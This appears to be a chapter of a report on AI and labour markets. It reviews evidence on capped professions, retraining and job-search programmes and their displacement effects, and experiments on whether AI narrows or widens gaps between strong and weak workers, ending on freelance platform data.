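Most expert posts have no cap, unlike Tamil Nadu's government posts and South Korea's elite university places. Unsuccessful candidates for a private job also have less reason to wait for years, since they can accept a lower offer or apply to another firm. Some examination study is useful too. Choi and Choi cite research showing that tuition improves pupils' results at school, and pupils keep what they learn in mathematics or English even if a university rejects them.

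How candidates in Tamil Nadu behaved when places disappeared may be the finding that best applies to AI. If AI cuts hiring in an occupation and people think the cut is temporary, many may keep training for it, as those candidates did.

Some occupations that AI affects have capped entry. Tamil Nadu's junior assistants are one example, because much government clerical work is handling documents. In medicine, American doctors need a hospital residency before they can practise independently. Since 1997, federal law has limited how many residencies Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, will fund, though hospitals may pay for more. The limit affects radiology, where AI can already help to read scans. In law, South Korea limits its law schools to 2,000 new students a year, and German states appoint only as many notaries as they think the public needs.

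Requiring a licence does not by itself cap the number of people who can enter a profession. American states require accountants and lawyers to pass examinations, but they do not fix the number who may pass. Programmers usually need no licence.

Where a cap exists, AI may reduce pay before it reduces the number of posts. Suppose a country trains 1,000 radiologists a year and its hospitals would hire 1,300 at current pay. If AI lowers demand to 1,100, all 1,000 still find posts, but hospitals compete less to hire them and pay tends to fall. Hospitals are still short 100 radiologists a year, and only a higher cap would provide them.

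## Evaluations of training and job-search programmes

Researchers have tested many job-training courses by offering places to randomly chosen applicants and later comparing their work and pay with those of the applicants who missed out. By this measure, the typical course helps its trainees a little, and a few courses help them a lot. Far fewer researchers have checked whether other people lost jobs as a result, and most of those who did were studying help with job search, which is cheaper than training and teaches less.

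### The average course

In August 2026 Anthropic published a review of the evidence by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, one of the company's economists. They combined 56 randomised American studies and considered experiments in Europe. On average, the offer of a place raised a person's chance of having a job by two to three percentage points and their earnings by about $1,000 a year. Each place cost about $13,000. Work Shift, a newsletter about education and work, cites slightly lower averages of 2 points and $800 from the full report. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), a separate review of 40 programmes for unemployed people, reports an employment gain of 2.6 points.

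Offering places to 100 people therefore costs about $1.3 million, puts two or three more of them in work and raises the group's combined earnings by about $100,000 a year. If each of the newly employed earns $25,000, they account for $50,000 to $75,000 of that, and the rest must come from higher pay or longer hours among people who would have found work anyway.

The government recovers more than half of its spending through extra tax and lower benefit payments, and Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that the programmes roughly break even overall. Calculations of this kind usually count everything a trainee gains as a gain to the economy. If this one does too, the average programme would lose money once losses to other people were included, for example if the trainees' extra $1,000 a year cost other workers $300.

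Most of the trainees in these studies were young or had low incomes, and they spent about six months learning to be nursing aides, IT support technicians or welders. The review left out apprenticeships and community colleges. It is therefore better evidence about getting people into a first steady job than about retraining a redundant accountant for another skilled profession. Roodman and Massenkoff caution that skilled professionals may need years of retraining to recover their old incomes.

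They also doubt that existing programmes could cope with mass displacement by AI, since effects of this size "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate". If ten million unemployed people each got a place and the average effect held, 200,000 to 300,000 more of them would have jobs, at a cost of $130 billion.

### Sector programmes

A small group of courses has done several times better. Sector programmes choose an industry that is short of workers, design the training with its employers, and place people directly into jobs there. According to Work Shift, a few have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. The review singles out Year Up, Project QUEST and Per Scholas.

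Year Up trains low-income adults aged 18 to 24 full time for a year, mainly for jobs in information technology and financial services. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Year Up's Original Model* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 2,544 of these adults at eight sites. Trainees also do internships, for which employers pay Year Up. These payments cover $16,700 of the $28,290 cost per participant, according to Arnold Ventures' *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*. Few firms would pay that much for interns who produced nothing, so the payments are some evidence that the training adds to output, although firms may also be paying for an early look at people they might hire.

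In a 2020 paper summarised in Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?*, Lawrence Katz and colleagues give three reasons for the large gains. The programmes train people for well-paid jobs, they provide certificates that other employers recognise, and they help people, especially women and people of colour, overcome barriers to hiring in high-wage industries. Roodman and Massenkoff add that successful programmes screen applicants intensively and keep track of which skills local employers want.

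Screening does not bias the trial results, because researchers hold the lottery after the screening, so the winners and losers are equally promising. But the results apply only to people who would pass the screening. A government that opened the same course to everyone should expect a smaller average gain.

The reasons Katz and colleagues give also have different implications for people outside the programmes. A technician who has learned to repair networks can do work that the employer needs. A certificate, or an introduction from a programme the employer trusts, may only move one capable applicant ahead of another, who then misses out on the job unless the employer has more vacancies than it can fill. Sector programmes look for industries with such shortages, which should keep displacement low at first. Displacement could rise if a programme kept growing after the vacancies had gone.

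Attempts to copy the successes have often failed. The best-known programme to be copied is the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, California, which greatly raised young trainees' earnings in a trial that began in the 1980s. The US Department of Labor then paid for copies in other cities, and the research organisation MDRC tested them in another randomised trial. Few sites ran the programme as San Jose had, and even those produced no lasting overall gain in employment or earnings.

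A new site can copy a programme's timetable and syllabus in a few weeks, but Roodman and Massenkoff report that it can take years to win employers' trust and learn to judge what a region's firms will need. Competition for the same vacancies cannot explain why copies failed in other cities, because the original programme was not placing anybody there. It could limit how far a good programme can expand in its own city.

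### Federal training and AI-exposed jobs

None of this shows whether people should train for work that AI can partly do. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines that question using records from the main US federal training programme, set up under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), and from its predecessor. The records run from 2012 to 2023 and cover courses ranging from nursing degrees to Python lessons.

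The study matched each trainee with someone who had received only help with job search. Both had left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group, with similar exposure to AI. The matching also took account of age, sex, education and location. The study then compared earnings over the three quarters after each person left.

Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, and the gain was roughly a third larger for trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees aiming for highly exposed occupations gained only $1,039. Hyman and colleagues describe this as a 29 percent penalty, but the figures don't cleanly compare two choices of course, because the $1,470 is an average for everyone who came from an exposed job, including some who were aiming for another exposed job.

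A gain of $1,470 a quarter is nearly $5,900 a year, about six times the average in the randomised trials. Part of the difference arises because the trials average over everyone offered a place, including those who never turned up, while Hyman and colleagues counted only people who trained and had earnings in every quarter they examined. They report that dropping the earnings requirement hardly changes the result.

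The larger worry is that trainees were not chosen at random. A caseworker decided who could enrol, and may have chosen more determined or better organised applicants, who might have earned more even without the course. If they would have earned an extra $500 a quarter anyway, a third of the apparent gain did not come from training.

Hyman and colleagues partly address the concern about selection bias. Trainees and their matches had similar earnings before the programme, even though the matching did not use past earnings. They also argue that comparing one group of trainees with another should largely cancel out any remaining bias. That would make the estimated penalty for aiming at AI-exposed work more reliable than the $1,470 estimate, but only if caseworkers selected people in the same way for both kinds of course. People who choose a data course may also differ from those who choose nursing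 in ways that were not recorded.

The data are also limited because occupation codes were complete for only 22 percent of training spells, though workers with and without codes looked similar. The exposure score dates from 2017, and the most exposed trainees had typically been customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. For much of the period, the study therefore covers people leaving routine office work, and it offers little guidance on whether to train as a lawyer or a programmer now.

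Most of the gain came from the final years, when employers were struggling to find staff. In a later version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for workers from exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI. They had earlier suggested that a course is a stronger signal when firms have to consider applicants they would normally pass over. If so, the programme would help less after mass layoffs, when firms would have plenty of applicants.

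*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which covers over 23 million WIOA records from 2017 to 2023, is less encouraging. It finds that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Participants' pay often recovered, but some of that recovery would have happened anyway, because people tend to enter these programmes when their earnings are unusually low. These findings are compatible with the more encouraging result, because very few people in the DeepMind sample received formal retraining and the study measures exposure by how routine the work is.

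The programme also rarely prepares people for expert jobs. Julian Jacobs, a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes in *AI & the Retraining Challenge* that about 200,000 people a year receive WIOA training vouchers, which cost about $500 million in total, or $2,500 each. He cites research by David Deming and colleagues showing that about 40 percent of participants train for low-wage support jobs. The most common of these, such as nursing assistant, pay less than $25,000 a year. Jacobs also suggests that retraining may fail partly because there are not enough skilled jobs to retrain for, but none of the evidence so far can test this.

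### Why an ordinary trial cannot find the losers

Suppose 2,000 people in a town are looking for work, and half would find it without any programme. A training provider offers places to 1,000 of the 2,000, chosen by lottery. The table shows two possible results.

| | The course leads employers to create jobs | The course only changes who is hired |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a place and found work | 550 of 1,000 | 525 of 1,000 |
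| Not offered a place and found work | 500 of 1,000 | 475 of 1,000 |
| Gain reported by the trial | 5 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Total who found work | 1,050 | 1,000 |

The trial's estimate is a 5-point gain in both cases. In the second, half of that gain is the displacement effect, and the town has no more people in work than it would have had without the course. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not help distinguish the two cases.

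In a small trial, such as one that trains 100 people in a city with a million workers, almost all the workers the trainees displace will be outside the trial. The comparison group is then hardly affected, so the estimate is about right for the trainees. It does not measure the social return, however, because the trial does not record the displaced workers' losses.

Researchers can test whether a programme affects people it does not serve by holding two lotteries. The first decides what share of eligible people in each area will be offered the programme, with some areas getting none. The second decides which people in each area receive the offer. Researchers can then compare people who were not offered the programme in areas that had it with similar people in areas that did not. Because chance decided which areas had the programme, a consistent difference between these two groups is evidence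 of such an effect.

Evaluations can also vary the share of people helped in each area. If trainees are taking jobs from others, their neighbours should usually do worse where more people get help. An area where everyone gets help shows what happens when nobody in the group gains a lead over the others.

### The French experiment

Between 2007 and 2010, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with the French government. They randomly assigned 235 areas to five groups, in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible job seekers would be offered intensive counselling. Nearly 30,000 people took part. According to J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, most were in their mid-twenties, all had at least a two-year degree, and none had found stable work for at least six months.

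Private agencies provided the counselling, and the government paid them by results, up to €2,100 per person. An agency earned money when someone enrolled, when that person got a contract of at least six months, and when they were still employed six months later. People who were not offered the counselling could still use the ordinary public service.

After eight months, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same areas who were not offered it. An ordinary trial would have compared only these two groups and shown a modest benefit. But the people not offered counselling were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than people in areas with no counselling. Compared with people in those untreated areas, people offered counselling were only 0.4 points more likely to have one, a difference too small to distinguish from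 zero.

Only 35 percent of those offered counselling enrolled, partly because nearly half already had some kind of job. This low take-up helps explain why the offer had so little effect on the group as a whole. If the 65 percent who did not enrol lost 2.1 points, as their neighbours did, those who enrolled must have gained about 5 points for the group's average gain to be 0.4 points. A comparison within the same areas would have shown a gain of about 7 points for those who enrolled.

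The estimated effect is even worse for an area as a whole. In an area with 1,000 eligible people, half of whom receive the offer, the average estimates imply that the 500 with an offer hold two more long-term jobs than they would have without the programme, while the other 500 hold about ten fewer. That is a net loss of about eight jobs, but it seems unlikely that career advice caused it, and the estimates are not precise enough to show that it did. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reaches the more sensible conclusion that the programme had very little net benefit.

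Displacement was greatest in weak labour markets and where job seekers competed mainly with other educated people. In the most competitive markets, people who were not offered counselling were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than people in untreated areas. One would expect this pattern if job seekers were in a queue, because someone who is overtaken can take the next job when firms have more vacancies than applicants, but may not find another when vacancies are few.

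David Card and colleagues reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found some evidence that job programmes work better when unemployment is high. But a programme's measured effect includes the harm it does to the comparison group, and in France that harm was worst where jobs were scarce. Some programmes may therefore have looked most effective where they created the fewest jobs. It is unclear how much of Card and colleagues' result this explains, because many evaluations were too small to affect their comparison groups.

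After twelve months, people offered counselling were no longer more likely than others in their area to have a long-term job. The extra jobs had all been on fixed-term contracts, and some of those had probably ended. So counselling got some people into jobs sooner by delaying others, who then caught up. This is milder than Thurow's job queue, where a clerk who loses a post to a graduate cannot return to it while the graduate holds it.

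### Sweden and Côte d'Ivoire

The results of one experiment with young French graduates might not apply to other countries or other job seekers. In Sweden, Maria Cheung, Johan Egebark and colleagues also used two lotteries, first among local employment offices and then among the newly unemployed people registered at them. The people selected had more meetings with caseworkers early in their unemployment.

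Cheung and colleagues found that extra job-search help shortened unemployment for those who received it but lengthened it for others at the same offices. They traced the gain mainly to vacancies that caseworkers passed on to job seekers. This helps explain the displacement, since telling someone about a vacancy does not increase the number of jobs available.

Cheung and colleagues found that the displacement arose in the labour market itself, and not because caseworkers had neglected their other clients to make time for the extra meetings. That cause would have been less worrying, because an office could have avoided the harm by hiring more staff. The French result is consistent with Cheung and colleagues' finding, because private agencies provided the extra counselling and the public service remained open to everyone else.

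In Côte d'Ivoire, Crépon and Patrick Premand studied a programme closer to training, which offered young people subsidised apprenticeships that combined work in a small firm with classroom teaching. They held one lottery among the young people who wanted an apprenticeship and another among the places that firms had offered, so the programme filled only some of those places. This allowed them to test whether firms that received a subsidised apprentice took on fewer ordinary ones.

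Firms cut back slightly on ordinary apprentices, but most of the subsidised places were additional. Unlike the agencies in France, this programme paid towards the cost of the places, and firms had work for the extra apprentices. Both conditions would tend to increase the number of places rather than just change who got them.

The Ivorian result is encouraging but narrower than the French one, because it concerns only the number of training places inside firms. An apprentice who later sets up as a mechanic may take customers from mechanics already in the town, and counting the apprentices at each firm would not detect that. Small workshops in Côte d'Ivoire are also quite different from hospitals or software companies, which may have fixed budgets or too few senior staff to supervise trainees.

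### Can results for job search be applied to training?

One objection to using the French and Swedish results is that the programmes taught people very little. Help with writing an application may get someone hired sooner, but it does not make them better at the job. A welding course, by contrast, can give an employer a worker who was not previously available. The firm may then accept an order it would otherwise have turned down, and hire other people to help complete it.

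Training can also reduce competition for the jobs that people leave. When a warehouse worker becomes a welder, the warehouse has a vacancy. While the worker is on the course, one fewer person competes for ordinary jobs. For all these reasons, a course that teaches skills employers lack would probably cause less displacement than was seen in France.

But search help can get people into work without displacing others if it fills posts that firms would otherwise have left empty because they could not find a suitable person. J-PAL's *Reducing search barriers for job seekers* lists ways it can help, such as showing people where to look and helping them communicate their qualifications to employers. The French programme could have filled such posts, but apparently did so too rarely to raise overall employment.

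Sector programmes teach skills, but they also select applicants, vouch for them and introduce them to employers. An ordinary trial cannot separate the effect of these services from that of the lessons. Some of the large gains at Year Up or Per Scholas could therefore come from the same kind of help that displaced other job seekers in France. Employers' payments for interns suggest that such help does not explain all of the gains.

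Training could displace other job seekers for longer than job-search advice could, because advice helps most during a single search, while a certificate can put its holder ahead of other applicants for years.

It is useful to ask how much displacement a programme could withstand, because the French results do not provide a fixed percentage to subtract from the returns to training. The average course in Roodman and Massenkoff's review could withstand almost no displacement, since it roughly breaks even before losses to other workers are counted. A programme that costs $28,000 and raises pay by $5,000 a year repays its cost in under six years. If half of that gain came at other workers' expense, repayment would take just over eleven years, which could still be worthwhile for trainees in their early twenties. This calculation assumes that the gain lasts and that pay reflects what people produce.

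### The trial nobody has run

To measure displacement from training for expert posts, researchers would need to train a different share of people in different areas, as Crépon and colleagues did with counselling. Some areas would offer no extra help, others search help alone, and the rest the same search help plus training. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of the skills from the effect of the search help.

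Trials usually follow only the trainees and the applicants who missed out. The researchers would also need records for people already working in the occupation, who may lose pay without losing their jobs, and a count of the posts. If training more people changed neither the number of posts nor their pay, that would be strong evidence that the number of posts was fixed. If pay fell and employers hired more people, the number would not have been fixed.

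A trial designed to measure displacement would need a longer follow-up than the three quarters in the New York Fed study. In Norway, firms took several years to adopt methods that made use of the extra graduates. A trial that ended after one year might find displacement that later disappeared, or miss displacement that began only after a growing number of trainees had filled the vacancies. The trial would also need to include occupations in which AI is reducing the hours of expert work, because a course that displaces nobody during a shortage may displace workers once the shortage ends.

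Such a trial would be difficult for occupations in which employers recruit nationally. A newly trained radiographer mostly competes for jobs at nearby hospitals, so any losses to other applicants would appear in the same area. A programmer may compete for remote jobs across the country, so losses would also spread to untreated areas, and a comparison between areas would miss them. Researchers could assign whole occupations to the programme instead, but they would have far fewer occupations to assign than the French trial had towns.

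Money is a smaller obstacle, since training 100 people in each of 200 areas at $13,000 each would cost $260 million, about half of what Jacobs says the federal government spends on WIOA vouchers in a year. Roodman and Massenkoff mainly recommend expanding a leading programme rapidly for a specific group of workers and measuring the results rigorously. The organisers could also measure displacement if they used a lottery to choose the areas and the share of applicants admitted in each. A lottery only among individual applicants would again leave out most of the people who might lose out to the trainees.

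## Controlled experiments on AI and the gap between strong and weak workers

The value of a training course depends partly on how much more a trained worker produces than an untrained one. AI could shrink that difference by helping weaker workers most, or widen it by helping people who already know the work. Most early experiments found that weaker workers gained more, but several later studies, mainly of programmers, have found larger gains for experienced people.

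### Writing, consulting and customer support

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave two writing tasks to each of 453 graduates who worked in jobs such as marketing and grant writing (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Typical tasks, such as writing a press release or a delicate email, took 20 to 30 minutes. A random half of the participants could use ChatGPT for the second task. Professionals from the same occupations then graded the work without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

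*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, also run in 2023, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which hires about 1 percent of its applicants. About half of them planned the launch of a new shoe, a job divided into 18 tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4 could do well.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents doing their normal jobs for a software company. The company introduced an assistant that suggested replies, built on the older GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare each agent's improvement with that of colleagues who did not yet have access.

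| Study | Average effect of AI | Weaker workers | Stronger workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 40% less time, 18% higher quality | Gained 1 to 2 points on a 7-point scale and saved about 10 minutes | Kept their grades and saved about 10 minutes |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 12% more tasks done, 25% faster, 32% higher quality | Quality rose 43% (bottom half) | Quality rose 17% (top half) |
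| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 15% more problems solved per hour | 36% more (lowest fifth) | No significant change, and slightly lower quality (top fifth) |

The consultants' figures of 43 and 17 percent compare each group's score with its own score on an earlier task. People who do badly once through bad luck tend to do better next time even without AI, so these figures probably overstate the difference between the groups.

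Noy and Zhang avoided this problem by comparing ChatGPT users with people who did not have it. Without ChatGPT, the correlation between a person's grades on the two tasks was 0.41, where 1 would mean that the first grade predicted the second perfectly. With ChatGPT, it was 0.14. The gap between strong and weak workers narrowed largely because most users submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing. Their grades were no higher than the grades for its unedited output.

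The customer-support assistant seems to have taught agents skills they could use without it. Its developer gave extra weight to top agents' conversations when training it, so weaker agents saw suggestions based on what the best agents already did. New agents without the assistant took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 solved problems an hour, while those who had it from the start took two months. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before it arrived. Breakdowns were rare, though, so the estimates for those periods are imprecise.

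A more recent experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba had similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports shorter customer-service chats and higher ratings, along with signs that AI disrupted the work of the best agents.

### People with different levels of education

Employers tend to hire people of similar ability for the same job, so these experiments reveal little about the gap between people with different levels of education. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) studied that gap in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss and had to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

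Without AI, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less education. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average better-educated participant ahead of about 71 percent of the less educated ones. Both groups improved with AI, but the less educated group improved more, so the gap fell to 0.139 standard deviations. If scores had the same spread, that would put the average better-educated participant ahead of about 56 percent.

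Everyone then answered further questions without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, so they had not simply let it think for them. They still scored 0.2 standard deviations below better-educated people who had also used it. Heavy users of the assistant did well on the main task even with little effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard on the task themselves. Participants chose how hard to work, so this comparison does not prove that effort caused the higher scores.

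### When stronger workers gain more

Cruces and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business assistant. On average, the assistant had no significant effect on revenue or profit, but it helped entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well and hurt those whose businesses had been doing badly.

This was a field experiment with real businesses, so it deserves as much weight as the studies that found a narrower gap. The results may differ because entrepreneurs have to decide which advice to follow. A shopkeeper who knows the local market can ignore a bad suggestion to cut prices, while a less capable one may follow it and lose money.

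Early trials with programmers produced results more like those in customer support. MIT Sloan reports that when Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer introduced a coding assistant, less experienced developers used it more and gained more from it. On average, developers completed 26 percent more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), senior developers who knew their company's code well had little or no measurable speed-up.

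Experience could even be a disadvantage. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or banned AI on 246 tasks done by 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. *One Developer Is All You Need* reports that AI slowed the developers down by 19 percent, although they believed it had made them faster.

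Coding agents, which plan and carry out whole programming tasks instead of suggesting the next few lines, seem to favour experienced developers. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study by Suproteem Sarkar of people using the agent in Cursor, a code editor. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6 percent more often. With older autocomplete tools, less experienced people had accepted more.

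Cursor reports that experienced developers also wrote more plans before coding. Developers who accept more code may not be producing more, because they could be checking it less carefully. But companies did not reverse significantly more code changes in the six months after the agent became the default, which is some evidence that developers were not checking less carefully.

Cruces and colleagues cite similar findings by Daniotti and colleagues, who studied more than 160,000 developers. Productivity gains were concentrated among experienced developers, and those early in their careers showed little sign of benefiting. Yet an earlier version of that study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), found that less experienced programmers were more likely to use AI. A trainee may therefore use AI more than a senior colleague and still gain less from it.

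Professional experience does not guarantee a gain from AI, however. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers at a company worked with and without an AI agent on two days. The agent did not help them finish more tasks, work faster or produce software that functioned better. Only one task, a repetitive one, went at least as well with the agent on both days. The developers' inexperience with agents was a major factor in these results.

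The evidence that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers comes mostly from randomised experiments, while much of the evidence that experienced workers benefit more from agents comes from observing developers at work. Experienced developers may have projects that suit agents better, or more freedom to choose what to hand over. A reversal of the narrowing therefore seems likely in programming but is much less certain in other occupations.

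### Who can check the work

The same AI system can narrow or widen the gap between strong and weak workers, depending on how long each takes to check its output. Suppose an expert takes two hours to write a report and a novice takes four. AI can draft the report almost instantly, but someone has to check it. If anyone can do that in 30 minutes, the expert and the novice become equally fast. But if checking takes the expert 30 minutes and the novice three hours, because the novice has to look up what the expert already knows, the expert goes from being twice as fast as the novice to six times as fast.

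Both novices and experts may also skip the check. The other half of the Boston Consulting Group consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interview notes from company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

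On the brand task, 84.5 percent of consultants without AI were right, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 alone and 60 percent of those who also had a short introduction to writing good prompts. The same introduction had slightly improved results on the shoe tasks. It may have encouraged people to rely on the AI more, which helps only when the AI is right, but the difference between the two AI groups on the brand task could be due to chance.

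Graders who did not know the correct answer rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judges work by how well it reads could therefore reward the people who checked their work least.

Hidalgo Pérez (2026), in *The AI-Driven Skill Premium*, includes the cost of checking in a model. In a simplified form, once AI is mature, a worker's gain from it is

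b − c/h

where b is the most that AI could add, c is how hard its output is to check, and h is the worker's expertise. If b is 0.8 and c is 0.4, people gain only if their expertise is above 0.5. If the output is much easier to check and c is 0.04, anyone above 0.05 gains. The first case resembles the brand task and the second resembles writing a press release. The model assumes this relationship, so it shows how a threshold could arise but is not evidence that there is one.

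Whether AI narrows or widens the gap also depends on how much of the job it does. An assistant that suggests replies gives a weak worker knowledge they lack while the worker still handles the conversation. With an agent, the worker mainly explains what is needed, divides it into manageable parts and checks the result, all of which are easier for someone who already knows the work. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites a study of 19 developers in which those who gave the agent a whole task were less successful than those who split it up.

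If AI becomes reliable enough that nobody has to check it, expertise no longer makes a difference and the gap closes again. Cruces and colleagues cite a model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality can rise and fall in this way as AI improves. But employers may then not need to pay anyone to do the work.

### From assistants to agents

The early experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than the systems available in late 2026. They also tested AI as a tool for someone who was still responsible for producing the work. The Remote Labor Index instead tests AI agents working alone. It gives them freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's.

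*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the index in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent.

A client who gave 100 such projects to the best agent in 2025 would have received two or three acceptable results, so an agent could hardly replace a freelancer. The client would now receive about 41, but would have to work out which ones. A client who can judge the results needs a freelancer only for the other 59 projects, while one who can't needs somebody to check all 100. Skill at judging work may therefore keep its value longer than skill at producing it.

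The index shows that AI can now complete many projects without the human worker assumed in the early experiments. It does not compare strong and weak workers, so it cannot show which of them gains more.

Programming tools have also changed quickly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* uses data on more than 100,000 developers to estimate how much each generation of tools increased the number of code changes developers made. Autocomplete raised the number by 40 percent. Adding agents that work interactively with the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180 percent.

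But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent. MIT Sloan attributes such differences to later stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and launching software. An experiment that measured only how fast people write code would miss these bottlenecks and any increase in demand for people who can review code.

Discouraging results can become outdated too. A current model might solve the brand problem that GPT-4 failed to solve, and the 19 percent slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. The early experiments are more useful for understanding why a gap narrows or widens than for predicting how large it will be with current tools.

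### What a course is worth

In an earlier example, a strong analyst wrote 10 reports a month and a weak one wrote 6. With AI, they wrote 13 and 12. Suppose each report is worth $500 and pay reflects output. Without AI, a course that turns a weak analyst into a strong one raises their pay by $2,000 a month, so a $12,000 course pays for itself in six months. With AI, the same course raises pay by only $500 a month and takes two years to pay for itself. But the analyst may now need much less training, as new support agents did when AI gave them suggestions.

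If agents instead widen the gap to 30 reports versus 10, becoming a strong analyst is worth an extra $10,000 a month at the same price per report. But a $12,000 course may not be able to teach what makes the strong analyst better. The consultants' short introduction to prompting did not teach them to notice when GPT-4 was wrong, and the advantage in the Cursor study was associated with years of experience.

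Some of the skill can probably be taught quickly. From the first day to the second, the code the robotics developers produced with the agent came closer in quality to the code they produced without it, though the software still mostly worked less well. A short course might teach people how to instruct an agent, but they would still need to understand robots to judge whether a robot's software will work.

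Practising with AI may also make that knowledge harder to acquire. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had people write code with or without an agent and then extend it without one. The agent helped with the first task, but its users understood their code less well and were no better prepared to extend it. Low-effort habits, such as accepting changes automatically, were associated with poorer understanding. These results fit Althoff and Reichardt's prediction that people learn less from simplified work.

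A narrower gap can also change how hard people compete for a fixed number of jobs. In Lazear and Rosen's tournament model, if AI halves the effect of skill on output and luck matters as much as before, extra training improves people's chances less, so they have less reason to train. That would reduce wasteful training, unless employers start to rank applicants by something else.

### Why these experiments cannot measure posts or pay

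If 100 agents at a support centre each become 15 percent more productive, 87 of them can handle the same number of chats. If faster support leads customers to ask for 15 percent more help, the centre still needs all 100. An experiment would show a 15 percent gain in both cases, because it measures each agent's output, not how many agents the employer needs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on changes in wages, overall demand for labour or the skills of the people the company hired. They found that fewer agents left after the company introduced the assistant, mainly because newer agents stayed longer. This is good for those agents, but if the number of posts stays the same, it leaves fewer vacancies for people training for the job.

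Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that everyone in these experiments does the same task, while junior and senior people in real firms often do different ones. For example, a new lawyer drafts memos while a partner manages clients. AI might improve a new lawyer's memos more than a partner's and still lead the firm to hire fewer new lawyers, because drafting memos is the part of the work that AI can take over. The experiments also leave out people who could enter an occupation once AI made its work easier.

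Noy and Zhang give an example from advertising. An agency might get the best results from one senior manager directing ChatGPT, or from ten junior employees who write prompts and edit the output. Either arrangement could make each person more productive, but the second would provide many more jobs. Pay would depend partly on whether checking the output still required an expert.

To measure these effects, researchers would have to give AI to everyone in some firms and no one in others, then record hiring and pay in both groups. They would also have to track competitors, since a firm that used AI to win customers could hire more people while its rivals cut jobs.

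## Evidence from online freelance markets

Freelance platforms record much of what the experiments leave out. On Upwork or Freelancer.com, a client posts a short job, freelancers from around the world bid for it, and the client picks one. The platform records the bidders' asking prices, qualifications and ratings, and which of them got the work. By contrast, few employers filling salaried jobs know what pay the candidates they rejected would have accepted.

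Competition for each freelance job is positional because usually only one bidder can win it. But freelancers can lower their price, which applicants for a job with a fixed salary cannot do, and clients can post more or fewer jobs. Researchers can therefore check whether skill still helps freelancers win jobs, whether price matters more than it did, and where freelancers go when work in their field becomes scarce.

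### What predicts who gets hired

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested whether AI leads clients to treat freelancers as interchangeable, as Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson's theory predicts. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers across 2.26 million contracts from the start of 2021 to March 2026. All had won at least one contract in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

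Siddiq and Zhang sorted the information a client can see into four groups: the freelancer's description of their own skills, their credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio), their reputation on the platform, and their hourly rate. They call the first three "human capital signals". Software converted the text into numbers, giving similar numbers to profiles with similar meanings. They then used all four groups in a statistical model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win in each quarter.

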